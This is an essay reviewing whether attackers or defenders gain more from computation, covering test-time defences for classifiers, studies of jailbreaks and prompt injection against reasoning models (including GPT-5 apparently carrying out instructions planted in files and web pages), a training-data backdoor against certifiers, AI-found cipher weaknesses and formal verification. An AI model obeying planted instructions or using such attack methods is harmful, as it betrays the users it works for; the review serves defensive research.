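The totals depend heavily on which reviews the paper includes. A review of attacks on models whose inner workings are hidden cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while a review of certified defences cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If we count a paper once for every review that cites it, there are 1.4 attack papers for each defence paper. Leaving out only the review of attacks lowers the ratio to 1.1, and leaving out only the review of certified defences raises it to 1.9. These counts are therefore weak evidence of a general bias towards attacks.

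Selective reporting cannot explain the failures of 2018 and 2020 either. Athalye and colleagues examined every ICLR 2018 defence that met their criteria, and Tramèr and colleagues reported on all 13 defences they had originally chosen. The defenders in these cases also benefited from publication, since leading conferences had accepted their papers with overstated claims.

The different standards matter more when people count broken defences. MeanSparse lost only about two points of robust accuracy and is still second on the leaderboard, but it counts as broken, just like a defence whose robust accuracy fell to zero. The count also leaves out the rise in the best robust accuracy from 44 to 74 per cent in six years.

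## Defences that compute after the input arrives

The designer of an image classifier usually fixes its parameters in advance, so the same parameters must withstand every small change to every picture. A defender who can also run computation on each picture when it arrives has less to settle beforehand. Judges who apply a standard to a tax shelter have the same advantage, since they only have to rule on the scheme in front of them.

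### Counter-Attack

Marro and Lombardi describe a defence of this kind, called Counter-Attack, which can be added to any classifier:

1. The classifier labels the incoming input.
2. The defender attacks that input, looking for a change of at most ε that would alter the label.
3. If there is no such change, the defender returns the label. If there is one, the defender flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to something slower and more reliable, such as a person.

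Suppose a machine labels apples "large" if they weigh 150 g or more and "small" otherwise, and a dishonest seller can add up to 10 g to an apple. The seller adds 8 g to a 145 g apple so that the machine would label it large. Counter-Attack checks every weight within 10 g of the measured 153 g, from 143 to 163 g, finds that some of them would be labelled small, and flags the apple.

This always works because distance is the same in both directions. If an attacker can get from *x* to *x*′ with a change of at most ε, the defender can get from *x*′ back to *x* with a change of the same size. The two inputs have different labels, so a complete search around *x*′ must find at least one input with a different label. The defender doesn't need to know what *x* was or how the attacker changed it. (Theorem 4.1, as printed, promises protection against changes of ε or more, which must be a slip for ε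 or less.)

A seller who can add 16 g could make the 145 g apple weigh 161 g. Every weight from 151 to 171 g counts as large, so Counter-Attack accepts the wrong label. To succeed, this attacker needs an input *x*′ that the classifier mislabels, such that every *x*″ within ε of *x*′ gets the same wrong label. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an *x*′ exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU classifiers, whereas running Counter-Attack is only NP-hard. The attacker therefore has the harder problem in the worst case. In practice, an attacker who can make changes much larger than ε will probably succeed easily, as a seller who could add 100 g would.

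This reverses the asymmetry that Marro and Lombardi found in training, but that result compares attacking a classifier with training it, while this one compares attacking a defence with running it. An ordinary ReLU classifier is already quick to run and NP-complete to attack. Counter-Attack makes both tasks harder by about one level of the hierarchy, and Marro and Lombardi show that the gap between running and attacking can't be wider than that. The defender also has to search around every input, including the honest ones.

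### The price in flagged inputs

Counter-Attack flags every apple from 140 g up to 160 g, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. The share of inputs it flags falls as the classifier becomes more robust, from all of them if the classifier is robust on none to zero if it is robust on every input. Marro and Lombardi therefore recommend using Counter-Attack in addition to adversarial training.

Tramèr (2021) shows in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a classifier with this kind of check labels unaltered inputs correctly only as often as the same classifier without the check labels inputs correctly under attack. The best-tested CIFAR-10 model labels 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, but at most 73.71 per cent when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8. A check that searched all changes of that size would therefore flag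 at least a fifth of the unaltered pictures that the model would otherwise have labelled correctly.

In return, Counter-Attack protects against changes up to twice its search distance, provided it would have accepted the original input. An apple accepted as small weighs less than 140 g, and it has to reach 160 g to be accepted as large. The seller must therefore add more than 20 g, although the defender searches only 10 g in each direction. More generally, two accepted inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels.

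Tramèr also proves the converse. Suppose a detector either flags or correctly labels any input altered by up to ε. It can be used to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. The classifier returns the detector's label unless the input is flagged. If it is flagged, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts and returns its label. The search can succeed because the original input is within range, and any input it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. Detecting attacks of one size is therefore equivalent to classifying correctly under attacks of half that size, if we ignore the time the searches take.

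This gives a quick test of whether a claimed defence is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Researchers had already broken many of these detectors completely.

Attackers can also exploit flagging by making the system give up on inputs it would otherwise answer. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz demonstrated this in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (2021). They added malicious examples to the training data, making up 1 per cent of it, so that a secret pattern on an input would stop the defender from proving the model's answer robust. This cut the share of provably robust answers by up to 95 percentage points. Inputs without a provably robust answer then go to the fallback, which may be a person with little time. Marro and Lombardi's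 guarantee doesn't cover such attacks, because their threat model doesn't count a flag as a success for the attacker.

### Quick attacks in place of exact ones

A complete search is slow. Marro and Lombardi's experiments took about 45,000 hours of processor time, or roughly an hour for each pair of picture and network. Most of that time was spent running an exact solver on small networks, the largest with about 80,000 parameters. With faster settings, their seven quick attack methods processed the same pairs in about eight hours on a desktop computer, or less than a second per pair.

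The quick methods overestimate the distance to the nearest picture with a different label by a few per cent. A defender can correct for this error, because a linear formula based on the methods' estimates accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the true distance. Three well-chosen methods did nearly as well as all seven.

Quick attacks weaken the guarantee because they can miss a change within ε that alters the label, although any input they flag is flagged correctly. Methods that calculate a lower limit on the distance to the nearest such change never accept an unsafe input, but they may flag safe ones. A defender can run both and use the exact solver only when they disagree.

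Marro and Lombardi measured the 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so it is little evidence of how well the quick methods would work on pictures chosen to defeat them. An attacker who knows which methods the defender uses could look for mislabelled pictures on which those methods fail, much as attackers in 2018 got around defences that hid the gradient.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a range of image-classifier defences that do extra computation on each picture. None was significantly better than a fixed model, and some made the underlying model weaker as well as slower.

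### One attack against every defender

Marro and Lombardi limit how much an attacker can change an input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, let the attacker submit any input at all, but limit how much computation each side can do. Defenders both answer inputs and flag suspicious ones. Three definitions describe what each side can achieve:

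- A transferable attack is a single method of producing inputs that works against every defender with less than a stated amount of computation. These defenders often answer wrongly, and they flag the inputs about as often as natural ones.
- An adversarial defence is a published model that rarely makes mistakes on natural inputs, together with a published rule for flagging. Against every attacker with less than a stated amount of computation, either the model answers mostly correctly or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. The defender may keep the rule's random choices secret.
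- An active adversarial defence also publishes a model and a rule, but the defender does further computation after seeing the inputs and answers with the result.

Transferable attacks exist for some tasks if public-key encryption is secure. Anyone can encrypt a message this way, but only the holder of a private key can read it. Suppose each natural question contains a bit (a 0 or a 1) in plain text and the same bit in encrypted form, and the correct answer is the bit that was encrypted. A model can easily learn this task by copying the plain bit. An attacker encrypts one random bit and puts another, chosen separately, beside it in plain text. A defender who can't break the encryption will answer about half of these questions wrong, and can't tell them from natural ones.

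A task without a transferable attack doesn't automatically have an adversarial defence. Each attack on it fails against some defender, but possibly a different one for each attack. An adversarial defence has to withstand all the attacks with one model and one rule.

Gluch and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no classification, one or the other must exist if the winning side can do roughly the square of its opponents' computation. Let *S* be the winner's computation, and suppose that a learner can master the task with somewhat less than √*S*. Then at least one of these exists:

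- a transferable attack of size about *S* that works against all defenders smaller than about √*S*
- an adversarial defence of size about *S* that withstands all attackers smaller than about √*S*.

If *S* is a trillion operations, √*S* is a million. The theorem treats the two sides alike and doesn't determine which wins on a particular task, such as recognising cats and ships.

The proof sets up a zero-sum game in which each side chooses a program of size about √*S*. The defender's payoff is the chance of answering the attacker's input correctly, plus a bonus for flagging it at a different rate from natural inputs. By the minimax theorem, this game has a value. An optimal mixed strategy might use an enormous number of programs, but Lipton and Young proved in 1994 that each side has a nearly optimal mixture of only about √*S* of them. A single program of size about *S* can contain the whole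 mixture, which explains the quadratic gap.

If the value of the game is low, the attackers' mixture is a transferable attack, because every small defender does badly against it. If the value is high, the defenders' mixture does well against every small attacker, and the designer turns it into an adversarial defence:

1. The designer trains an ordinary model and publishes it.
2. The flagging rule secretly tosses a coin to choose one of two tests. One test flags whatever the mixture would flag, and the other flags any input on which the mixture and the published model disagree.
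3. If the mixture flags an attacker's inputs at an unusual rate, the first test reveals them. Otherwise the mixture must be answering most of them correctly. The published model then either answers most of them correctly too, or disagrees with the mixture unusually often, which the second test reveals.

The theorem's guarantees are weak, though. With one choice of settings, it guarantees either an attack that makes every small defender wrong at least 21 per cent of the time, or a defence that is wrong less than 54 per cent of the time unless the flagging rates differ by at least 0.1 percentage points. Tossing a coin to answer yes-or-no questions would give wrong answers only 50 per cent of the time. Another choice lowers the defence's error limit to 25 per cent, but the guaranteed difference in flagging rates is then only 0.005 percentage points, and the attack has to cause errors only 10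 per cent of the time.

Gluch and colleagues call the result good news either way, because designers can use the defence if it exists and otherwise stop looking for one at that scale. The result would be more useful if there were a practical way to find out which case applies.

### Questions with many right answers

The proof depends on each question having only one right answer, so that when two classifiers disagree about a picture, at least one is wrong. Generative tasks have many valid answers, so a disagreement doesn't reveal a mistake. Two good summaries of the same article, for example, may have almost no sentences in common.

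Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap in computation is slightly less than quadratic. The task uses a long calculation that must be done one step at a time, even with many computers. Each question gives the state of the calculation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is any state at least √ℓ steps further on, with its own proof. For a question about step 10,000, the answer must come from step 10,100 or later. Half the questions are encrypted so that people can calculate with them without reading them.

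Natural questions are nearly always about the first few steps. A designer who has enough compute for a trillion steps of training can save a few later states and use them to answer all such questions. But every valid answer is also a valid question, so an attacker can keep giving the model its own answers. Each round moves the calculation forward, and after about two million rounds it reaches a state that training never reached. The attacker encrypts the first question that the model gets wrong, so that it looks like any other encrypted question. The whole attack takes much less computation than training the model.

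An active defender can answer that question by continuing the calculation, still encrypted, from the state the question contains. An attacker limited to about a trillion steps can't produce a question about a state much later than that, so about a million more steps are enough. The defender doesn't have to guess how far the attacker will get, because the question supplies the starting point. This procedure also defeats every transferable attack of that size, so the task has an active defence but neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence.

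The active defender's advantage comes from using more computation for each answer. The theorem only rules out published models that take far fewer than √*S* steps to run (a million in this example). If a published model could take that long on each question, the designer could publish the active defender's procedure. Gluch and colleagues prove a similar result for data, in which the active defender trains on about *K* examples and then needs about √*K* fresh ones.

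Both results rest on strong cryptographic assumptions. The running-time result relies on encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data and ties keys to identities, a calculation that parallel computers can't speed up much, and short proofs that can be extended after every step. No such separation exists for yes-or-no classification, because the designer can turn an active defence into an ordinary one by flagging disagreements. It remains open whether every generative task has a transferable attack or an adversarial defence when the gap is quadratic or larger.

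### Reasoning models under attack

Gluch and colleagues present their result as formal evidence that language models can become more robust by computing for longer before they answer. The evidence is indirect because their active defender does a separate calculation that doesn't use the trained model, so experiments on real models are more informative.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early models that reason at length before answering. In some tests, the prompt contained a sum and a passage the model had been told to ignore. The attacker could write anything in that passage, and tried to make the model answer 42 or the right answer plus one. In other tests, the attacker hid instructions in a web page. When the attacker's effort was fixed, the success rate usually fell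 towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained the models against these attacks.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. They kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five levels of computation, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Level of computation | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
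|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The averages are rough because each is based on only 20 successes. Even at the highest level, about one attempt in 23 worked. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 99 per cent at the lowest level.

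More reasoning didn't help when the rules were ambiguous. An attacking program used to extract forbidden information removed signs of bad intent from a request until it was no longer clear that answering broke a rule. It succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its rules to the law, since more time to think may help a judge apply the law but doesn't close loopholes in it.

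Attackers can also interfere with the model's reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. At most levels of computation, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned for longest. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model got stuck in unproductive loops in these cases, and that attackers could cause this on purpose. Defenders can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, but they can't assume that a model has used its computation well because it has used a lot.

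Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in 12 open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 per cent. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. Longer reasoning made no clear difference to whether models refused harmful requests.

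The effect reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. With 100 tokens of reasoning, another model's reasoning was free of the planted instructions about 90 per cent of the time, but with 16,000 tokens the figure was below 20 per cent, since each extra token is another chance for the instructions to appear. Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the reasoning includes a secret key, anyone who can read it has the key, but a model that considers a planted instruction and then ignores it may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always solve the problem, because a model may act on an instruction by using a tool before it has finished reasoning.

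Altered pictures are harder to resist. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46 per cent of these pictures fooled o1 at first, and 39 per cent still did with the most computation.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps only if the model can already interpret the altered picture well enough to follow the instructions it was given. They tested three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained an insult, and the attacker altered the picture to make the model repeat it. Telling the model to ignore any text in the picture made the attack much harder against the most robust model but made little difference to the middle one, and the attack still succeeded against the model with no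 adversarial training. In another test, longer reasoning did little to help a reasoning model until the researchers made the part that processes pictures more robust. Computation after the input arrives therefore seems to supplement adversarial training, not replace it.

Greater general ability doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in files, web pages and other material that 19 models had to read while working on a computer. On average, 19.6 per cent of these attacks succeeded. The rate was 26.3 per cent for GPT-5, compared with 12.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning time, since the models differ in many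 other ways.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried separate programs that check what a model reads for signs of an attack. On a set of tasks where 58.2 per cent of attacks had succeeded, two such programs lowered the rate only to about 44 per cent. Warning the model about planted instructions lowered the rate to 14.3 per cent, with almost no extra computation. The attackers in this test didn't adapt to either defence, so both may work less well against attackers who do.

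## Cryptography and machine-checked proof

A well-designed cipher withstands attackers who adapt, know exactly how it works and have far more computing power than its users. Only the key is secret, and if the cipher has no weaknesses, an attacker can do no better than try keys one by one.

### The cost of a longer key

A key of 128 bits (0s and 1s) has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the right key in half that time.

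Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker has to search but adds very little to the user's work. AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key means about 40 per cent more work for the user and makes the attacker's search 3.4 × 10³⁸ times as long.

A large number of keys doesn't by itself make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet people solve such puzzles for fun by looking for the most common letters. Cryptographers look for shortcuts in AES by attacking weakened versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that the company's Mythos model found on a version with 7 rounds instead of 10. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster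 than the best earlier one, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take more than a million years at 10¹⁸ messages a second.

### One-way functions

Nobody has proved that AES has no fast shortcut. Any such proof would have to show that one-way functions exist. A function *f* is one-way if a computer can quickly work out *f*(*x*) from *x*, but any fast method given *f*(*x*) for a random *x* has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same result. Multiplying two large prime numbers seems to be one-way. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product.

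If P equaled NP, there would be no one-way functions, which are functions that are quick to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose an attacker has a few messages along with their encrypted forms, and asks whether some key that begins with 0 would produce those encrypted forms. Anyone can check a proposed key quickly, so this is an NP question, and a computer could answer it quickly if P equaled NP. The answer gives the attacker a first bit that works. The attacker then asks about the second bit, and continues until 128 questions have given a complete 128-bit key. The same method would reverse any function that is quick to compute.

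Even if P differs from NP, ciphers may not be secure, because NP problems could be hard only in rare cases, and a cipher needs typical keys to be hard to find. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds consistent with what mathematicians have proved.

| World | What is true there | What defenders can have |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or near enough in practice | No secure ciphers with short keys |
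| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but hard cases are difficult to find | The same |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to find, but not together with their solutions | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Ciphers for people who share a key, and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Private messages between people who have never shared a secret |

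Pessiland is the worst world for designers. Designers there can easily write puzzles that nobody can solve, but a cipher needs puzzles that its users can solve and attackers can't. A proof that P and NP differ would rule out at most Algorithmica. Most cryptographers work as if they live in Cryptomania. The defender's advantage is still a conjecture, supported mainly by decades of failed attacks.

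The evidence of security is stronger for some ciphers than for others. Green (2026) explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that designers of shared-key ciphers can make the scrambling as messy as they like. Public-key encryption needs a function with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder reverse the function easily, and people have found only a handful of mathematical problems with the right structure. Too few researchers have studied even the older problems to be certain that no good attacks remain.

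### The one-time pad

One cipher, the one-time pad, is secure in all five worlds. Its key is a random string of bits as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1 and leaves it alone where the key has a 0. With the key 0110, for example, the message 1011 becomes 1101.

An attacker who sees the encrypted message 1101 can try all 16 keys, but they produce each of the 16 possible messages once, with nothing to show which is right. The key 1101 would mean the message was 0000, and the key 0010 would mean it was 1111. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because the encrypted message contains no information about the original except its length.

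The one-time pad requires a key as long as everything the users will ever send, and they have to exchange it in secret beforehand. They can use the key only once, because an attacker who compares two messages encrypted with the same key can see exactly where the originals differ. The pad also doesn't stop anyone from altering a message, since changing an encrypted bit changes the same bit of the decrypted message. Most people therefore use a short key and accept that its security rests on an unproved assumption.

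### Cryptographic weaknesses found with AI

Assumptions about particular mathematical problems sometimes fail. HAWK is a proposed system for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a program. It had survived two years of expert review for a US standard when Mythos found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. According to Anthropic, the attack cut the work needed to recover the key of a small version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

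The attacker's work still grows exponentially, so HAWK's designers could restore its security by doubling its key size. But longer keys would remove much of HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. Researchers broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, completely in an hour on a laptop.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that each company, while testing models it hadn't released, had discovered that some of the ciphers and related methods used to secure the internet are weaker than people had believed. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, not in a recent programming mistake, so it was there from the start. The companies said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. NIST (2026), the agency that publishes those standards,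 also said it remained confident in them.

Three days earlier, the US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA had said that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but were not an "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Neither statement specifies an algorithm or the resources an attack would require.

Outsiders have tried to work out which systems the discoveries affect. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, advised operators to record where they use certain older algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the list included the 256-bit elliptic curves used in much public-key cryptography, but not larger curves or the older RSA system. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's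 earlier guidance had already specified the larger curves and RSA. The public wording is consistent with both readings.

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mistakenly linked the advisory to papers that Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found are unrelated to those papers. One of the papers describes a new attack on the two standards, but the attack needs a quantum computer and far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography.

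The December findings show that experts had overestimated the security of some important systems. Pimpale (2026) had warned that this might happen in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*. The findings don't show that one-way functions or public-key encryption are impossible. We don't know what kind of weakness the companies found. If it resembles HAWK's, the attacker's work still grows exponentially with key length, so longer keys would help. If the work grows only as a fixed power of key length, users will have to switch to systems based on different mathematics.

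Switching ciphers can't protect messages that attackers have already copied, because they can read those messages whenever the old cipher fails. A software patch, by contrast, stops future attacks on the computers that install it. Switching also takes a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and according to Otto, the US government's deadline for federal agencies is 2030. Hurst points out that some federal sites still lack a security measure for internet names that agencies had to adopt by December 2009.

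Designers can reduce the risk by combining two systems based on different mathematics, so an attacker has to break both. A panel of cryptographers that reviewed the lattice papers recommends this, according to Martin. About 70 per cent of browser traffic to the internet company Cloudflare already uses one of the new standards, usually together with an older algorithm.

### Proving that a program is correct

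Even a perfect cipher is useless if the program that runs it leaks the key. Before attacking the mathematics, Mythos had found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, all caused by programmers' mistakes. Formal verification can rule out such mistakes. Developers write down exactly what a program must do, prove that it does so, and have a computer check every step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tested.

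The proof usually relies on an invariant, a condition that is true when the program starts and that no step can make false. Suppose a bank's program can only transfer money between accounts, and each transfer takes exactly as much from one account as it adds to another. Each transfer leaves the total unchanged, so the developers have to check only this one kind of step to prove that no series of transfers, however long or cleverly chosen, can create money.

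The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel that controls which parts of a computer other programs can use. Klein and colleagues described its proof in 2009. They wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including the development of new tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144. With the same effort per line, verifying an operating system of 30 million lines would take nearly 70,000 person-years.

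But nobody has to verify everything. If seL4 keeps programs apart, a flaw in one can't give an attacker control of the others except through connections the designer allowed. seL4 is the kind of small core that Anderson thought software companies wouldn't build. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second, similar kernel would take only about six person-years, because they could reuse their tools and methods.

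### Flaws outside the proof

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be incomplete. For example, a specification for a sorting program might require only that the output be a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet it, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. A proof also depends on assumptions about everything the program relies on. The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some of the kernel's own code, such as its startup code, worked correctly.

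Experiments have found flaws in the parts of verified software that the proofs don't cover. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor, and CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the program's meaning. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested it and other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs and checks whether they give the same results when translated by different compilers. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. CompCert's wrong translations came from parts that its proof didn't cover. One problem was in the description of the processor, which didn't limit the size of a number that had to fit into 16 bits. After the CompCert team fixed these bugs, six processor-years of testing found no more wrong translations.

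Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or made them return wrong answers. Most of the bugs were in the connection between verified code and unverified code, such as the operating system's functions for files and networks. The others were in the specifications or the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the communication protocols that the developers had proved correct.

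In both studies, the proved parts held up much better than ordinary software usually does. An attacker has to look for flaws in the unproved part instead, which helps the defender only if that part is small or hard to reach.

A correct proof may also cover too little of what users want. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, treat the defence of a computer network as a game in which the defender and attacker take turns. Given an exact safety requirement, a program can determine whether the defender can always meet it:

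1. It marks every situation that breaks the requirement.
2. It marks any situation in which the attacker can move to a marked one.
3. It marks any situation in which all the defender's moves lead to marked ones.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing more to mark.

If the starting situation is unmarked, the defender can stay safe forever by always moving to unmarked situations. If it is marked, the attacker can force a failure whatever the defender does. The time needed to mark the situations grows in proportion to the number of situations and moves, but the number of situations grows quickly. In Hsain and Almuhammadi's model, each machine has five possible conditions, so 20 machines have about 95 trillion combinations.

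All five tested networks met the stated requirement, which set no minimum number of clean machines. When simulated attackers and defenders learned to play against each other, an average of 80.7 per cent of machines stayed clean in one network, but only 22.7 per cent did in another.

### Languages that rule out a class of flaw

A full proof is impractical for most developers, but many can choose a language that prevents one kind of mistake in every program. If a program written in C tries to use the twelfth item in a list of ten, it may read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which could be a password. A memory-safe language such as Java or Rust checks whether the item exists and stops the program if it doesn't. Rust's compiler also tracks which part of a program controls each piece of data, and rejects programs that might use the data after giving up the memory that holds it. Programmers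 get these guarantees without writing a proof themselves, though they have to write code that the compiler accepts.

Google reported that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, as developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages. By 2025 it had found only one potential memory vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust code, and fixed it before release. The mistake was in a section marked "unsafe", where programmers take over some of the checks from the compiler.

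These languages don't prevent other kinds of mistake. A shop's program can refund the same order twice in any language, and an attacker may still take a website offline by making a safe program stop. These languages help most when the remaining code is simple enough to check in other ways.

### AI and the cost of proof

Proofs suit AI well because a computer can reject wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. An internal version of Claude found the results in Anthropic's lattice papers. Anthropic published the papers with versions of the proofs in Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical reasoning.

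People still have to make sure the computer checked the right statement. Lean confirmed that the proofs follow from the formal statements of the results, but Martin reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the papers. Green notes that formulating a theorem correctly often requires human experts. Results without machine-checked proofs take even longer to check. Mythos found its attack on AES in one week, but two researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

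AI may therefore reduce the work of writing proofs much more than the work of deciding what to prove. That could still help a lot. The main specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, so someone who trusts the proof checker can review those and skip the 200,000 lines of proof. But the lattice results are theorems about mathematical objects with agreed definitions. To verify a program, developers also have to describe the hardware, the other software it uses and what its users need, which is where Csmith and Fonseca's team found mistakes.

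### Exact requirements and the freedom to choose

Ciphers and verified programs favour the defender under two conditions. One is that designers can state a narrow requirement exactly, which nobody can do for recognising a cat in a picture. A standard requirement for a cipher is a game in which an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the user encrypts one of them, picked at random, and the attacker guesses which. The cipher passes if no fast attacker is right noticeably more than half the time.

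The other condition is that designers can choose a system built to meet the requirement. Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. Verification is still possible because developers only have to prove that the program they choose to write is safe. Klein and colleagues changed seL4's code in dozens of places just to make the proof easier. Someone who has to prove an existing operating system safe has much less freedom to do this.

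Institutions such as elections and markets rarely meet either condition, but *Exponentially harder isn't hard enough yet*, a one-paragraph blog post, suggests that they might come to favour defenders anyway. In a good cipher, the attacker must do exponentially more work than the defender. The post conjectures that the same may be true when voters try to choose good representatives or buyers try not to overpay for advertised goods, but that people aren't yet intelligent enough for the attacker's extra work to become prohibitive.

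Suppose that whenever voters spend *k* hours studying a candidate, a campaign needs 2*ᵏ* hours of work to deceive them. If voters spend five hours, the campaign needs only 32, which it can easily manage. If AI assistants did the equivalent of 30 hours of study for each voter, the campaign would need about a billion hours, or more than 500 years for a staff of 1,000. On this view, attackers win today because *k* is small, and a moderate increase in *k* would stop them.

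The argument's weak point is that the post assumes exponential growth without giving evidence for it. If a campaign needed only ten hours of work for each hour that voters spent studying, AI that helped both sides equally would leave the balance unchanged. A cipher gets its exponential gap from a random secret that the attacker doesn't know. In an election the attacker holds most of the secrets, because candidates know their own plans and voters have to guess. If a dishonest candidate behaves exactly like an honest one until the election, no amount of intelligence will let voters tell them apart.

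The limited evidence from AI models doesn't suggest exponential growth either. In a test by Zaremba and colleagues, people trying to make o1-preview break its rules needed only about twice as many attempts at the highest level of reasoning as at the lowest.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds however intelligent the voters are. Voters also disagree about what makes a good representative, so they can't give their assistants a common requirement to check. Since one vote rarely changes a result, each voter has little reason to pay for a thorough investigation.

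The conjecture is more plausible for shopping. Someone who wants a particular model of washing machine at the lowest delivered price can state that goal exactly, have an assistant check every seller, and keep the savings. Advertisers would probably respond by making products harder to compare, for example by using a different model number in each shop. The assistant would then have to judge which machines are equally good, a requirement that is much harder to write down.
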